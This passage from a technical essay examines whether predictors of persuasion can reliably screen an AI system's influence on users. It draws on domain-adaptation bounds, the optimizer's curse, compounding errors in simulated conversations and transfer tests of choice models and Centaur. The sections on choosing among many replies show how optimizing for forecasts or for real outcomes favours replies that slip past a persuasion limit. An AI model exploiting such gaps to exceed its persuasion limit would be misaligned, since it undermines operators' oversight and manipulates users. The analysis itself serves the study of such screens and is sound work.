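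More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose people in two worlds respond identically to every survey text, but a conversation moves them by 2 percentage points in one world and 12 in the other. Both worlds produce the same survey records, so even an infinite number of records could not distinguish them. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for systems that never take some action in some contexts. It concludes that the remedy is either to assume a link between the unseen cases and the seen ones or to intervene to produce the missing cases. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments at several sites. Adding participants at each site makes that site's result more precise but adds no new comparison between sites.

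A neural network will still produce a forecast for a conversation, and the forecast may be good, but its accuracy depends on some pattern in the old data continuing into the new. The link between factual claims and persuasion is one such pattern. It held for many conditions, but predictions based on it underestimated how persuasive the coached debaters were.

A more cautious approach is to calculate a range. Suppose that 80 percent of a system's messages resemble the old data and have a known effect of 3 pp, and that the other 20 percent have no counterpart in that data. If agreement in the control group averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, the unfamiliar messages could change it by between −60 and 40 pp. The average effect overall is then between −9.6 and 10.4 pp. Assuming that no message moves people by more than 15 pp on average narrows this to between −0.6 and 5.4 pp, which still doesn't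 guarantee that the effect stays within a limit of 5 pp. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops ranges of this kind and finds that they can be narrower than conventional confidence intervals under realistic conditions. They are unlikely to be narrow when a large share of the messages is new.

### A bound that allows for changed responses

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on a predictor's error in a new setting that doesn't assume an unchanged response. Their theorem covers yes-or-no predictions, for example whether a reader will sign a petition. Let H be the set of predictors that a training method could produce, and let h be any one of them. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of messages grows,

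error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½·d + λ.

The first term, error_old(h), is the share of old cases that h gets wrong. A developer can estimate it from old cases held out from training.

The second term measures how different the old and new inputs are. Any two predictors in H disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair. Because d doesn't depend on how people responded, a developer can study it with unlabelled messages. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, but they note that this underestimates d, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

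The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new settings that any single predictor in H can achieve. The predictor that achieves it is h*.

The proof starts with the new cases that h gets wrong. In each of them, either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree, so error_new(h) is at most error_new(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on new cases. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher than the rate on old cases. On old cases, h and h* can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most error_old(h) + error_old(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because error_new(h*) + error_old(h*) = λ.

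λ can't be estimated without new outcomes. Suppose the messages and readers look the same in both settings, so d = 0, and the predictor makes no mistakes on the old data. If the new readers respond as the old ones did, λ is 0 and the predictor is always right. If 40 percent of them give the opposite answer because they distrust AI, λ is 0.4 and the predictor is wrong 40 percent of the time. The old records and the new messages are the same in both cases, so a developer can tell the cases apart only by observing how the new readers respond. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and add that anyone with enough new outcomes to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt the old predictor.

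They ignored λ in their experiments, which involved predicting whether Amazon reviews of books, kitchen goods and other products were positive. That was reasonable, because words of praise mean much the same across these products. We have less reason to expect a single rule for persuasion to work for both a researcher's survey text and a conversation with an assistant.

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. A network flexible enough to tell surveys from conversations could learn a separate rule for each, which would make λ small, but the same flexibility raises d to nearly its maximum of 2. The bound then allows an error rate of 100 percent.

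Some methods try to reduce d by training a model to ignore whatever distinguishes the two settings. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that this can greatly increase the lowest joint error, λ. In persuasion, for example, a model that ignores whether the other party can reply would treat surveys and conversations alike, but it would lose information that may explain why conversations persuade better. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to remove λ from the bound, but the term that replaces it depends on how well the true responses in one setting predict those in the other, and measuring that also requires new outcomes.

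The original theorem doesn't directly cover effects in percentage points. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that researchers have extended the bound to errors on a continuous scale, as long as the errors have a maximum. A predicted effect comes from two forecasts, one with the message and one without it, so an operator would still need to bound the error of both.

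### Choosing the best of many replies

Optimization changes which messages people receive in a way that depends on the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a system drafts 12 replies, and a predictor forecasts how far each would move the user. The true effects, relative to the average reply, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each forecast is the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

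The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 pp. The highest of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast is about 1.63 × 3.6 ≈ 5.9 pp. Real differences between replies account for only 2² / (2² + 3²) = 4/13 of the variance in the forecasts, and error accounts for the rest. The true effect is therefore on average 4/13 of the forecast, or about 1.8 pp for the chosen reply.

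Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about 2 with thirty (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, points out that the choice may still be sensible. In the example, the reply with the highest forecast is the best bet, and only the estimate of its effect is wrong.

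The forecasts in this example are unbiased in the sense that replies that truly move people by 2 pp get an average forecast of 2 pp. They are not calibrated, because that would require replies with a forecast of 2 pp to move people by 2 pp on average. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge about how much options typically differ, which here means multiplying every forecast by 4/13. The highest of the 12 corrected forecasts is about 1.8 pp, which matches the selected reply's actual effect, so a calibrated predictor would not have overestimated it.

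The factor 4/13 is correct only for data with the same spread of true effects and the same prediction error as the calibration data. Suppose an operator calibrates a predictor on texts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp, then applies it to AI replies whose true effects have a standard deviation of 5 pp. The best of 12 corrected forecasts is about 2.9 pp, but that reply's true effect is 7.0 pp. If the average reply has no effect, the operator would approve this one under a 5 pp limit even though its true effect exceeds the limit. A shift can also make the corrected forecast too high, for example if the predictor's error grows while the true effects stay the same. Without new outcomes, the operator can't tell which of these has happened. Conformal methods, which use past errors to put a range around each forecast, depend on a similar assumption that new cases resemble old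 ones.

If the predictor's errors vary between types of reply, selection also favours the types it predicts least accurately. A forecast of 4 pp with an error of 1 pp corresponds to a true effect of about 3.2 pp, while a forecast of 6 pp with an error of 6 pp corresponds to only 0.6 pp. Choosing the higher raw forecast picks the second reply, despite its smaller true effect. A system that searches widely will probably find many replies unlike anything in the training data, and the predictor's errors on those replies are likely to be large.

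So far the selected reply has usually been less persuasive than its forecast, which is the safer error when the goal is to limit influence. If an operator instead chooses the reply with the lowest forecast, it will usually be more persuasive than forecast. For example, if the average reply moves people by 6 pp and a cautious operator sends the reply with the lowest raw forecast of the 12, the forecast will be about 0.1 pp and the true effect about 4.2 pp. The operator has then reduced the effect by about 1.8 pp, rather than the 5.9 pp implied by the forecast.

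A system may also select replies by their real outcomes, for example if its developer trains it on whether users donate or subscribe. If 12 replies all have a forecast of 0 pp, their true effects still vary because the forecasts contain errors, with a standard deviation of √(2² × 3² / 13) ≈ 1.7 pp. The most persuasive of the 12 moves people by about 2.7 pp on average, and the most persuasive of 1,000 such replies by about 5.4 pp. Since the predictor forecasts no effect for any of them, training on real outcomes favours the replies whose effects it underestimates.

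These figures are for a system that always identifies the most persuasive reply, and for replies whose errors are independent. In real training, selection would be less efficient because donations and clicks are noisy, and replies to the same user may share errors. The direction of the bias doesn't depend on these details. It therefore matters a great deal whether a system optimizes for the forecast or for the real outcome, and experiments in which a reward model directly picks the reply test only optimization for the forecast.

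### Errors over many turns

A predictor that forecasts a user's next reply from the real conversation so far receives correct input at every turn. But an operator who wants to predict a conversation's effect before it takes place has no real replies to use. One solution is a simulated target, a model that generates replies in place of the user. The system responds to each simulated reply, and the model then replies to that response, so its later inputs depend on its own earlier outputs.

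An early mistake can then make the rest of the simulated conversation unrealistic. If the simulated user accepts that an electric car will save money when a real user would have asked about the battery, the system moves on to closing the sale, and every later turn is part of a conversation the real user would not have had.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for programs that learn to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from records of the expert's behaviour. In persuasion, the expert is the person whose judgment the model predicts. If the model makes a mistake with probability ε per turn when its inputs come from real records, it can make up to ε·T² mistakes when it runs on its own for T turns.

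In the worst case, a single mistake makes all later replies wrong. If the first mistake occurs at any given turn with a probability of about ε, a conversation of T turns will have roughly ε·T²/2 wrong replies on average. With ε = 0.02, a 7-turn conversation would average 0.54 wrong replies, compared with 0.14 if mistakes didn't spread. A 30-turn conversation would average 7.7 instead of 0.6. The formal bound, ε·T², is looser, at 0.98 for 7 turns and 18 for 30.

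Errors grow much more slowly if the conversation can recover from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound of u·T·ε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over afterwards. A user who cares about the battery will probably bring it up a turn later, whatever the system says in between. If a mistake adds at most two wrong replies, u is 2 and the bound for 30 turns is 1.2 wrong replies. Trust may be harder to recover, because a simulated user who never notices a false claim will stay trusting, while the real user may doubt everything the system says from then on.

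The ε in this second bound is the error rate on the situations that the model creates, which the original records don't contain. Ross and colleagues reduce it by letting the model act, asking the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and adding the answers to the training data. They tested this method on a driving game and Super Mario Bros. The equivalent for persuasion would be to show real people the conversations a simulated user produced and record how they would continue them, which again requires new human data.

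More recent results are less pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied models trained to give high probability to the expert's recorded actions, the usual way of training language models. They show that the amount of data needed doesn't have to grow with the number of steps if the total score has a fixed range and the set of possible models is not too complex. A belief measured once at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a fixed range, but a count of wrong replies can grow with every turn. If the score can grow in this way and the expert, like a person, doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, quadratic growth is unavoidable unless something like recovery is possible.

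So a simulated target could get many individual replies wrong and still predict the final change in belief fairly well. But the theory assumes that the model's training records come from the environment in which it will run. In persuasion, the environment is the system that writes the other half of the conversation. If a developer trains the simulated target on conversations with last year's system and runs it against this year's, its inputs change even before it makes a mistake.

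Reweighting old conversations to match the new system is also difficult, because the weights multiply from turn to turn. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to write each of its messages in a particular conversation, that conversation has a weight of 2⁷ = 128 after seven turns. A dataset could therefore overlap well with the new system's individual messages but hardly at all with its whole conversations.

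### Few cases for each kind of person

Personalization causes a similar problem with people. SocSci210 has 400,491 participants, but ten yes-or-no facts about a person define 1,024 kinds of people, which leaves an average of about 391 participants of each kind. Spread across the dataset's 1,194 experimental conditions, those 391 amount to about one participant of a given kind for every three conditions. Twenty facts would define more kinds of people than the dataset has participants.

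Even 391 people are too few to measure a small effect. Suppose that half of them read the same message, the other half serve as a control group, and answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect would extend about 5 pp in each direction, which is as large as the limit in the example specification. Narrowing the interval to 2 pp in each direction would take about 2,400 people of each kind.

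Predictors get around this by assuming that similar people respond in similar ways, so that data on one nurse helps predict how another will respond. The assumption works well if effects vary little from person to person. Personalization helped only slightly in the British political experiments, which is some evidence that effects do vary little, at least with basic facts such as age and party.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap quickly becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. The paper compares treated and untreated groups, but the same mathematics applies to old and new data. Suppose a dataset mixes equal numbers of old and new cases, and each case, given its features, has at least a 10 percent probability of coming from either source. Then no classifier can identify the source correctly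 more than 90 percent of the time, and no importance weight is above 9. If there are 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the old and new averages can differ by at most about 0.27 on a typical feature, and with 10,000 features the limit falls to about 0.027.

Long texts and detailed user profiles have thousands of features, and real datasets are unlikely to match that closely. But many features are strongly related, which relaxes the limit, and others don't influence how people respond. D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap is much easier to satisfy if a short summary captures all the relevant differences between the groups. But it is hard to know whether a summary omits something that matters for persuasion.

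Personalization makes records from a system already in use less informative for filling these gaps. If the system mentions broken sleep to every night worker and no one else, the records don't show how night workers respond to other arguments or how day workers respond to this one. A developer then can't tell whether the argument is persuasive or night workers are easier to persuade. Randomly varying the arguments would solve this, but some users would get a reply that the system rates as worse.

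### What the theory leaves to measurement

These bounds give the worst case, and real errors may be far smaller. In the experiments by Ben-David and colleagues, the measured distance between books and DVDs alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed more error than random guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. Yet the distance between product types correlated well with the loss from training on one and testing on another. In experiments by Foster and colleagues on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copied behaviour got no worse as the number of steps increased.

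So a large bound means that a persuasion predictor's accuracy on old data doesn't guarantee its accuracy on new data, but it isn't evidence that the predictor will fail. Judging whether it will fail also requires facts about people, including how much the true effects of AI replies vary, how fast conversations recover from a simulated user's mistake, and whether people respond to an assistant as they would to a survey text.

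Measuring outcomes on new cases may not require as much data as the original training did. Ben-David and colleagues calculate the best mixture of old and new data for a word-count model with 1,600 features, assuming the old and new data differ about as much as the product-review datasets they studied. Under their bound, once a developer has about 3,130 new cases with known outcomes, even an unlimited supply of old cases is no longer worth using. Each product review has a clear label, but a person's answer after a conversation is a much noisier measure of the conversation's effect, so a predictor of persuasion would probably need considerably more new cases.

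## Tests of choice predictors on datasets they were not trained on

Researchers who study choices between gambles have measured how much accuracy predictors lose on new data. They fit a model to one dataset and record its transfer error, which is its error on another dataset. These tests don't involve persuasion, but they help to show which kind of shift reduces accuracy, because some change the participants but keep the task, while others change the task.

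### The same task in a laboratory and online

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared choices13k with CPC15, a laboratory dataset that later became part of CPC18. CPC15 covers 150 gamble problems and 446 participants at two Israeli universities. The task was almost the same in both datasets, because the choices13k interface was designed to match the laboratory one. But each student made 750 decisions and earned about 45 shekels on average, while each choices13k crowd worker made about 200 decisions for much less money.

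Thomas and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and tested them on held-out problems from both. CPC15 is too small to train a neural network from scratch, so they first trained the network to imitate the psychological model BEAST on artificial problems. The table gives each model's typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
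|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Network, after imitating BEAST | Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Random forest | Online | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Network, after imitating BEAST | Online | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Network without BEAST | Online | 13.9 | 11.4 |

Every model was more accurate on problems from its own dataset. The network trained on laboratory data lost the most accuracy, with its error rising from 7.3 to 16.6 percentage points on the online data. Some of that increase is noise, because only about 16 people answered each online problem. But a network trained on the online data had an error of 10.0 percentage points on the same problems, so noise can account for at most about 36 percent of the laboratory network's squared error.

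The laboratory network was also more accurate than the random forest on laboratory problems but less accurate on online ones. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and this one also received features from psychological theory. Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training source, which here would have led them to pick the worse model for the new setting.

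The two datasets share few problems, so Thomas and colleagues compared networks' forecasts instead of people's choices. They took one network trained on laboratory data and another trained on online data, ran both on all the choices13k problems, and studied where the forecasts differed. The prizes and probabilities alone explained 12 percent of the variation in this difference. Adding simple comparisons, such as which gamble pays more on average, raised the figure to 49 percent, and adding features from psychological theory raised it to 58 percent. The forecasts differed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other.

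The clearest cases are problems in which one gamble dominates the other. Gamble A dominates gamble B if, for every amount of money, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more, and for some amount it is more likely. Suppose A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5, 5 and 90 percent, and B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10, 5 and 85 percent. Nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose B. In 95 percent of such problems in each dataset, the better gamble received between 84 and 100 percent of choices in CPC15 and between 62 and 97 percent in choices13k. The online answers in choices13k were closer to an even split, and the network trained on them learned to avoid extreme forecasts.

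Thomas and colleagues suspected that the crowd workers' choices were noisier, so they added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's forecasts. In their model, some participants guess at random, and the rest choose as the students did but less consistently. If the laboratory network forecasts that a share p will choose a gamble, the corrected forecast is

0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × σ(0.624 × ln(p/(1 − p))),

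where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A forecast of 95 percent becomes 76 percent, and a forecast of 60 percent becomes 55 percent. This reduced the error on online problems from 16.6 to 12.4 pp, the best result of any model based on laboratory data. It also increased the error on laboratory problems from 7.3 to 12.0 pp, so the correction works for these crowd workers and not for people in general.

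The estimates 0.276 and 0.624 came from fitting the noise model to choices13k, so the corrected network did use data from the new setting. Their standard deviations were only 0.0015 and 0.0038. With 1 percent of the data, the standard deviations would be about ten times larger, but the estimates would still be precise enough for a useful correction. If a shift has a simple form and someone guesses that form correctly, a small amount of new human data can remove most of the loss.

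This is the best evidence that changing the participants and setting can alter responses to the same task, which is a concept shift. It doesn't identify the cause, because the people, pay, place and number of decisions all changed together. A good fit also doesn't prove that 28 percent of the workers were guessing. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which crowd workers behaved much like laboratory participants but more variably, and other research in which crowd workers did better on attention checks.

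Inattention is a particular problem for a limit on persuasion. If 28 percent of a survey panel answer without regard to what they read, a message that moves attentive readers by 4.1 percentage points (pp) will appear to move the panel by about 3 pp. A predictor trained on that panel would forecast about 3 pp for everyone, which is too low for people who read every word because they asked the question themselves.

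### Lotteries from 44 groups of participants

Estimating how large transfer errors usually are requires more than two datasets. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 economics papers, with between 72 and 8,906 answers per group. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. The participants stated their certainty equivalent for each of several lotteries with two possible prizes, which is the sure amount of money they valued as much as the lottery. For example, a person might value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $4.

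Andrews and colleagues compared economic formulas with two flexible methods with no built-in economic theory, which they call black boxes. The formulas were expected utility with one adjustable number and prospect theory with up to four. The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts an answer from the answers to similar lotteries.

When the training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

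Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness that puts such gaps in context. It is

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error).

Completeness is 0 for a model that does no better than the naive rule and 1 for a model that no other can beat with the same inputs. Liang cites several studies of lotteries and simple games in which economic models came close to 1. But completeness describes performance on a single source of data, so a model can score 1 and still fail on data from another source.

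To test transfer, Andrews and colleagues trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each transfer error by the lowest error that any of the models reached when fitted to the target group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted to that group. The middle 90 percent of the ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest's bad cases were thus far worse than prospect theory's, although its good cases were equally good.

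These ranges are also forecast intervals for a new group. They assume exchangeability, meaning that the new group is like another draw from the source that supplied the first 44, but they assume nothing about how people choose. Adding the new group makes 45 groups and 1,980 ordered pairs. By construction, the upper limit is at least as high as 95 percent of the original 1,892 ratios, and therefore at least as high as 90.8 percent of all 1,980. Under exchangeability, the new ratio behaves like a random draw from the 1,980, so it exceeds the upper limit at most 9.2 percent of the time. The same argument works for the lower limit, so the interval contains the new ratio at least 81 percent of the time.

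The interval covers the average error over a group of participants, so errors on single lotteries can be much larger. Limiting the error on every message would need a stricter bound.

Andrews and colleagues also calculate what happens when the new group comes from a different source. Suppose that no kind of dataset is more than Γ times as likely, or less than 1/Γ times as likely, in the new source as in the old one. They reweight the old transfer errors accordingly and take the worst case if the weights are unknown. With τ = 0.95, n = 44 known groups and r = 1 group used for training, the upper limit then holds with a probability of at least

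τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²).

That gives 90.8 percent for Γ = 1, 59 percent for Γ = 5 and 28 percent for Γ = 10. Because of the overlap problem, the guarantee does not hold if the new source produces kinds of data that the old one never did.

### Changed people and changed lotteries

Learning the quirks of one group of people does not seem to explain why the black boxes transferred badly. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the paper that covered 30 countries. Participants in 29 of the countries had valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the last had valued 23 of the 27, so moving between countries changed the people but barely changed the inputs. The forecast intervals for transfer error were then indistinguishable between the economic formulas and the black boxes.

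The black boxes seem to do worse because the lotteries change. In a small example from Andrews and colleagues, a model is trained only on the fact that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. It must then predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise. A decision tree predicts $3, the only value in its training data. Expected utility fitted to the same answer predicts just under $11, because its formula relates the value of one lottery to the value of another. If people value the second lottery at $11, the tree's prediction is $8 too low and expected utility's is nearly right.

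The full data support this explanation. Andrews and colleagues used only features of the lotteries, not people's answers, to predict much of the variation in how badly the random forest did relative to prospect theory. The best single predictor was whether the training lotteries all had the same prizes. In the three groups where they did, the random forest's transfer error was predicted to be 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times in the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap, presumably because three groups cover more kinds of lottery.

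AI persuasion involves both new people and new kinds of message. These results suggest that a flexible predictor will work about as well as a formula on new people, but may do much worse on new kinds of message unless it has learned a rule that connects them to the old kinds. Persuasion has no obvious counterpart to prospect theory that could supply such a rule, since the link between factual claims and persuasion doesn't always hold.

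### Centaur on experiments outside its training data

A language model may be less dependent on its behavioural data than a random forest, because it has already learned from a large amount of text how situations relate to each other. The best evidence comes from the published version of the Centaur research. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested the model on experiments that were absent from Psych-101. Three of the tests changed progressively more:

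- In the two-step task, people make a choice that leads to a second choice, where they can win a reward. Psych-101 contains a version about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. The test used a version about magic carpets.
- In Maggie's farm, people choose repeatedly between three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 contains similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three.
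- The last test used logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

The table gives each model's geometric-average probability for people's actual responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
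| Maggie's farm | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more paradigms, covering moral decisions, economic games, learning about natural categories and rewards, behavioural propensities, and a task with long sequences of decisions. They report that Centaur captured behaviour in all six, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently. A version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion also transferred less reliably, so some of its ability to generalize seems to come from the language model's size.

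On Maggie's farm, a new task, the flexible model Centaur beat the psychological model, the opposite of what Andrews and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because the studies trained their models differently. Binz and colleagues fitted the psychological model to a single similar experiment with two options and applied it unchanged to a task with three, where it did little better than random guessing. Centaur had learned from many such tasks, some with more than two options. Andrews and colleagues trained every model on the same narrow data. So broad training data can partly replace theory, provided that the new task falls within the range of the training tasks.

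On logical reasoning, the least familiar domain tested, Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did, but it gave those responses a probability of only 19 percent. Questions on the Law School Admission Test usually have five possible answers, and if these did too, a model that gave each answer a probability of 20 percent would have done slightly better. The score may also include other kinds of response that are harder to predict. In either case, the result shows that the extra training helped, but not that the forecasts were good.

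Centaur's input in these tests also included each participant's earlier responses, so it could have succeeded partly by continuing a pattern. Someone who has pressed the same key eight times will probably press it again, whatever the story is about. In some tasks, Binz and colleagues gave Centaur its own earlier choices instead, so it had no real person's pattern to follow. In one two-option task, its average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. But that task was part of Psych-101, so the result doesn't show that Centaur can simulate people in unfamiliar experiments.

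### Criticisms of Centaur

If Centaur mostly continues patterns, its forecasts should change too little when the instructions change. For example, if an experimenter told people to pick the gamble they like less, they would reverse their choices, but a model that ignored the instructions would keep predicting the original ones. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered Centaur's instructions to test whether it understands its tasks or relies on superficial statistical cues. They concluded that the model is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions.

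Liu and Ding tested only four tasks. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur still did best when its context was intact, so it must make some use of the text. Liu and Ding also didn't address Centaur's results on unseen experiments, which are hard to explain by memory alone. An outside researcher told Live Science that the critique had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider project, which seems right. Persuasive messages influence people through their wording, so a predictor that responds weakly to changes in wording would give similar forecasts for a mild message and a forceful one.

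Other critics have found that Centaur exceeds human limits. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it can recall far more digits than people can and produce reaction times no human could match. A predictor with this flaw might make predictions as if a user remembered all 25 claims in a long conversation, when a real user remembers three or four. Its training data would reveal the flaw only if they included tasks hard enough for people to fail.

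Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's creators never gave people the text versions of the experiments. In the go/no-go task, for example, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another, often under time pressure, whereas Centaur reads a description of what happened. A good score on the description doesn't show that people reading it would respond in the same way. The objection is weaker for written persuasion, because the user and the predictor can read the same message.

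Orr and colleagues also argue that Centaur contains no mechanisms of thought and could fit almost any regular data, including behaviour that no human would show. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related point about the two-step task, in which some people plan ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mixture but has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first choices by planning, so the match in behaviour doesn't show that it works as people do.

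A forecaster doesn't need to explain the mind, but its lack of a mechanism becomes a fault when the inputs change. Prospect theory transferred well between lotteries because it had a rule that also held for lotteries it had not been fitted to. Centaur may contain such rules in a form nobody can read, but an operator can find out only by testing it on each new kind of case.

### Decision models and a field experiment

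The experiments described so far used small sums of money and people who knew they were in a study. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also includes a field experiment with real job applicants. The paper compares ten decision models with eight chat-style language models. A decision model is a new kind of AI model that takes a situation, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers build decision models for jobs such as sorting customer requests, not for predicting people. Saxena and colleagues classed four of the ten as frontier models because they scored highest on a general benchmark of decision-making.

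The first human data came from a survey in which American households said how an unexpected 10 percent change in earnings would affect their spending. Each question had seven possible answers, and the models received descriptions of 1,000 households. All four frontier decision models matched the distribution of human answers better than every language model did. Most of the language models did worse than a rule that gave all seven answers equal probability, because their answers were concentrated in a narrow range.

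The second dataset covered five economic games about traits such as trust, fairness and willingness to take risks. The frontier decision models again matched the spread of human choices better in nearly every comparison. The language models were better at giving the most common answer, and several of them scored higher than people on a test of how typical an answer is. A model can do this by never giving the less common answers. If 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B, a model that always chooses A gives a more typical answer than a randomly drawn person 40 percent of the time, while a second randomly drawn person does so only 24 percent of the time.

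In the field experiment (Mas and Pallais, 2017), applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home. The researchers varied the wages, so one applicant might see $19 an hour for the office and $16.50 for working from home. As the pay gap grew, the share of applicants who chose the lower-paid alternative fell gradually. The frontier decision models reproduced this gradual change, while language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. The average distance from the human results was 1.14 for the best decision model and 1.55 for the best language model, where 0 is a perfect match.

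The shape of this curve matters for predicting influence. An average usually changes because some people near the point of indifference switch sides. A model that treats everyone alike predicts no effect until a message is strong enough to switch everyone, and then an effect of 100 percentage points. A screen based on such a model would pass weaker messages that actually shift the average by 5 or 10 points.

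Saxena and colleagues removed estimated inattention from both the human and the model results before comparing them. Mas and Pallais had estimated that 25 to 30 percent of applicants chose at random, based on how many took the less flexible job even when it paid $5 less. Using a different method, Thomas and colleagues inferred a similar share of guessers, 28 percent, in choices13k. Nearly all the models had inattention rates below 10 percent, and most were close to zero. Models that have learned to answer carefully will therefore predict what attentive people do and overestimate how consistently a real population responds.

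The test of transfer is also weaker than it appears. The models' developers trained them after the human data had been published, so the training text may have included the results. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this is likely. A model trained on a study's results won't necessarily reproduce them, but because it might, good performance on a well-known experiment is poor evidence of how the model would perform on one nobody has run yet.

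### How researchers chose the inputs

None of these tests used inputs chosen to push people toward a particular choice. The lottery studies used prizes and probabilities chosen to measure attitudes to risk. The field experiment offered a real job, but the researchers still varied the wages to measure people's preferences, not to recruit as many people as possible for one arrangement.

Average transfer errors can therefore be much smaller than the errors a persuasive system would encounter. Across the choices13k problems, the gap between the forecasts of Thomas and colleagues' two networks had a standard deviation of about 16 pp. A system might search 12 random problems and use the one where the laboratory network most underestimates a choice relative to the online network. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the gap on that problem would be about 26 pp larger than the average gap. This increase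 would come only from how the problem was selected, since the people and the range of possible problems would be unchanged.

Selection also undermines the forecast intervals, because a dataset that a system has searched for is not like a new draw from the old source. Andrews and colleagues discuss a similar problem with new policies, where data from before and after a change are unlikely to be exchangeable. Their method still works if there are enough earlier changes, each with a model trained beforehand and data collected afterwards. For persuasion, an operator would need a series of earlier AI systems, with a predictor fitted before each release and its error measured on real users afterwards. If the next release is exchangeable with 19 earlier ones, its error has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the largest of those 19.

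## Predicting the effects of messages in survey and field experiments

Unlike those tests of choice, many survey and field experiments test attempts to change attitudes or behaviour, such as an appeal to get vaccinated, so they are closer to the influence attempts a predictor would have to screen. They also require the predictor to get the difference between the treated and control groups' answers right, and a model can get this difference wrong even when it predicts each group's answers well.

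Suppose support for a carbon tax averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who read no message and 62 among people who read one. A model that forecasts 61 for both groups misses each average by only 1 point, but it predicts that the message has no effect. A model that forecasts 40 and 42 correctly predicts the 2-point effect, even though both forecasts are 20 points too low.

### Seventy survey experiments

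In *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (2026) tested whether a language model can predict such differences. They collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All had nationally representative samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out disappointing results.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered as invented participants without extra training on human answers. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, its prompt contained the study design, the answer scale and a profile with the participant's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. Ashokkumar and colleagues used the difference between the simulated groups' answers in an experiment as the predicted effect.

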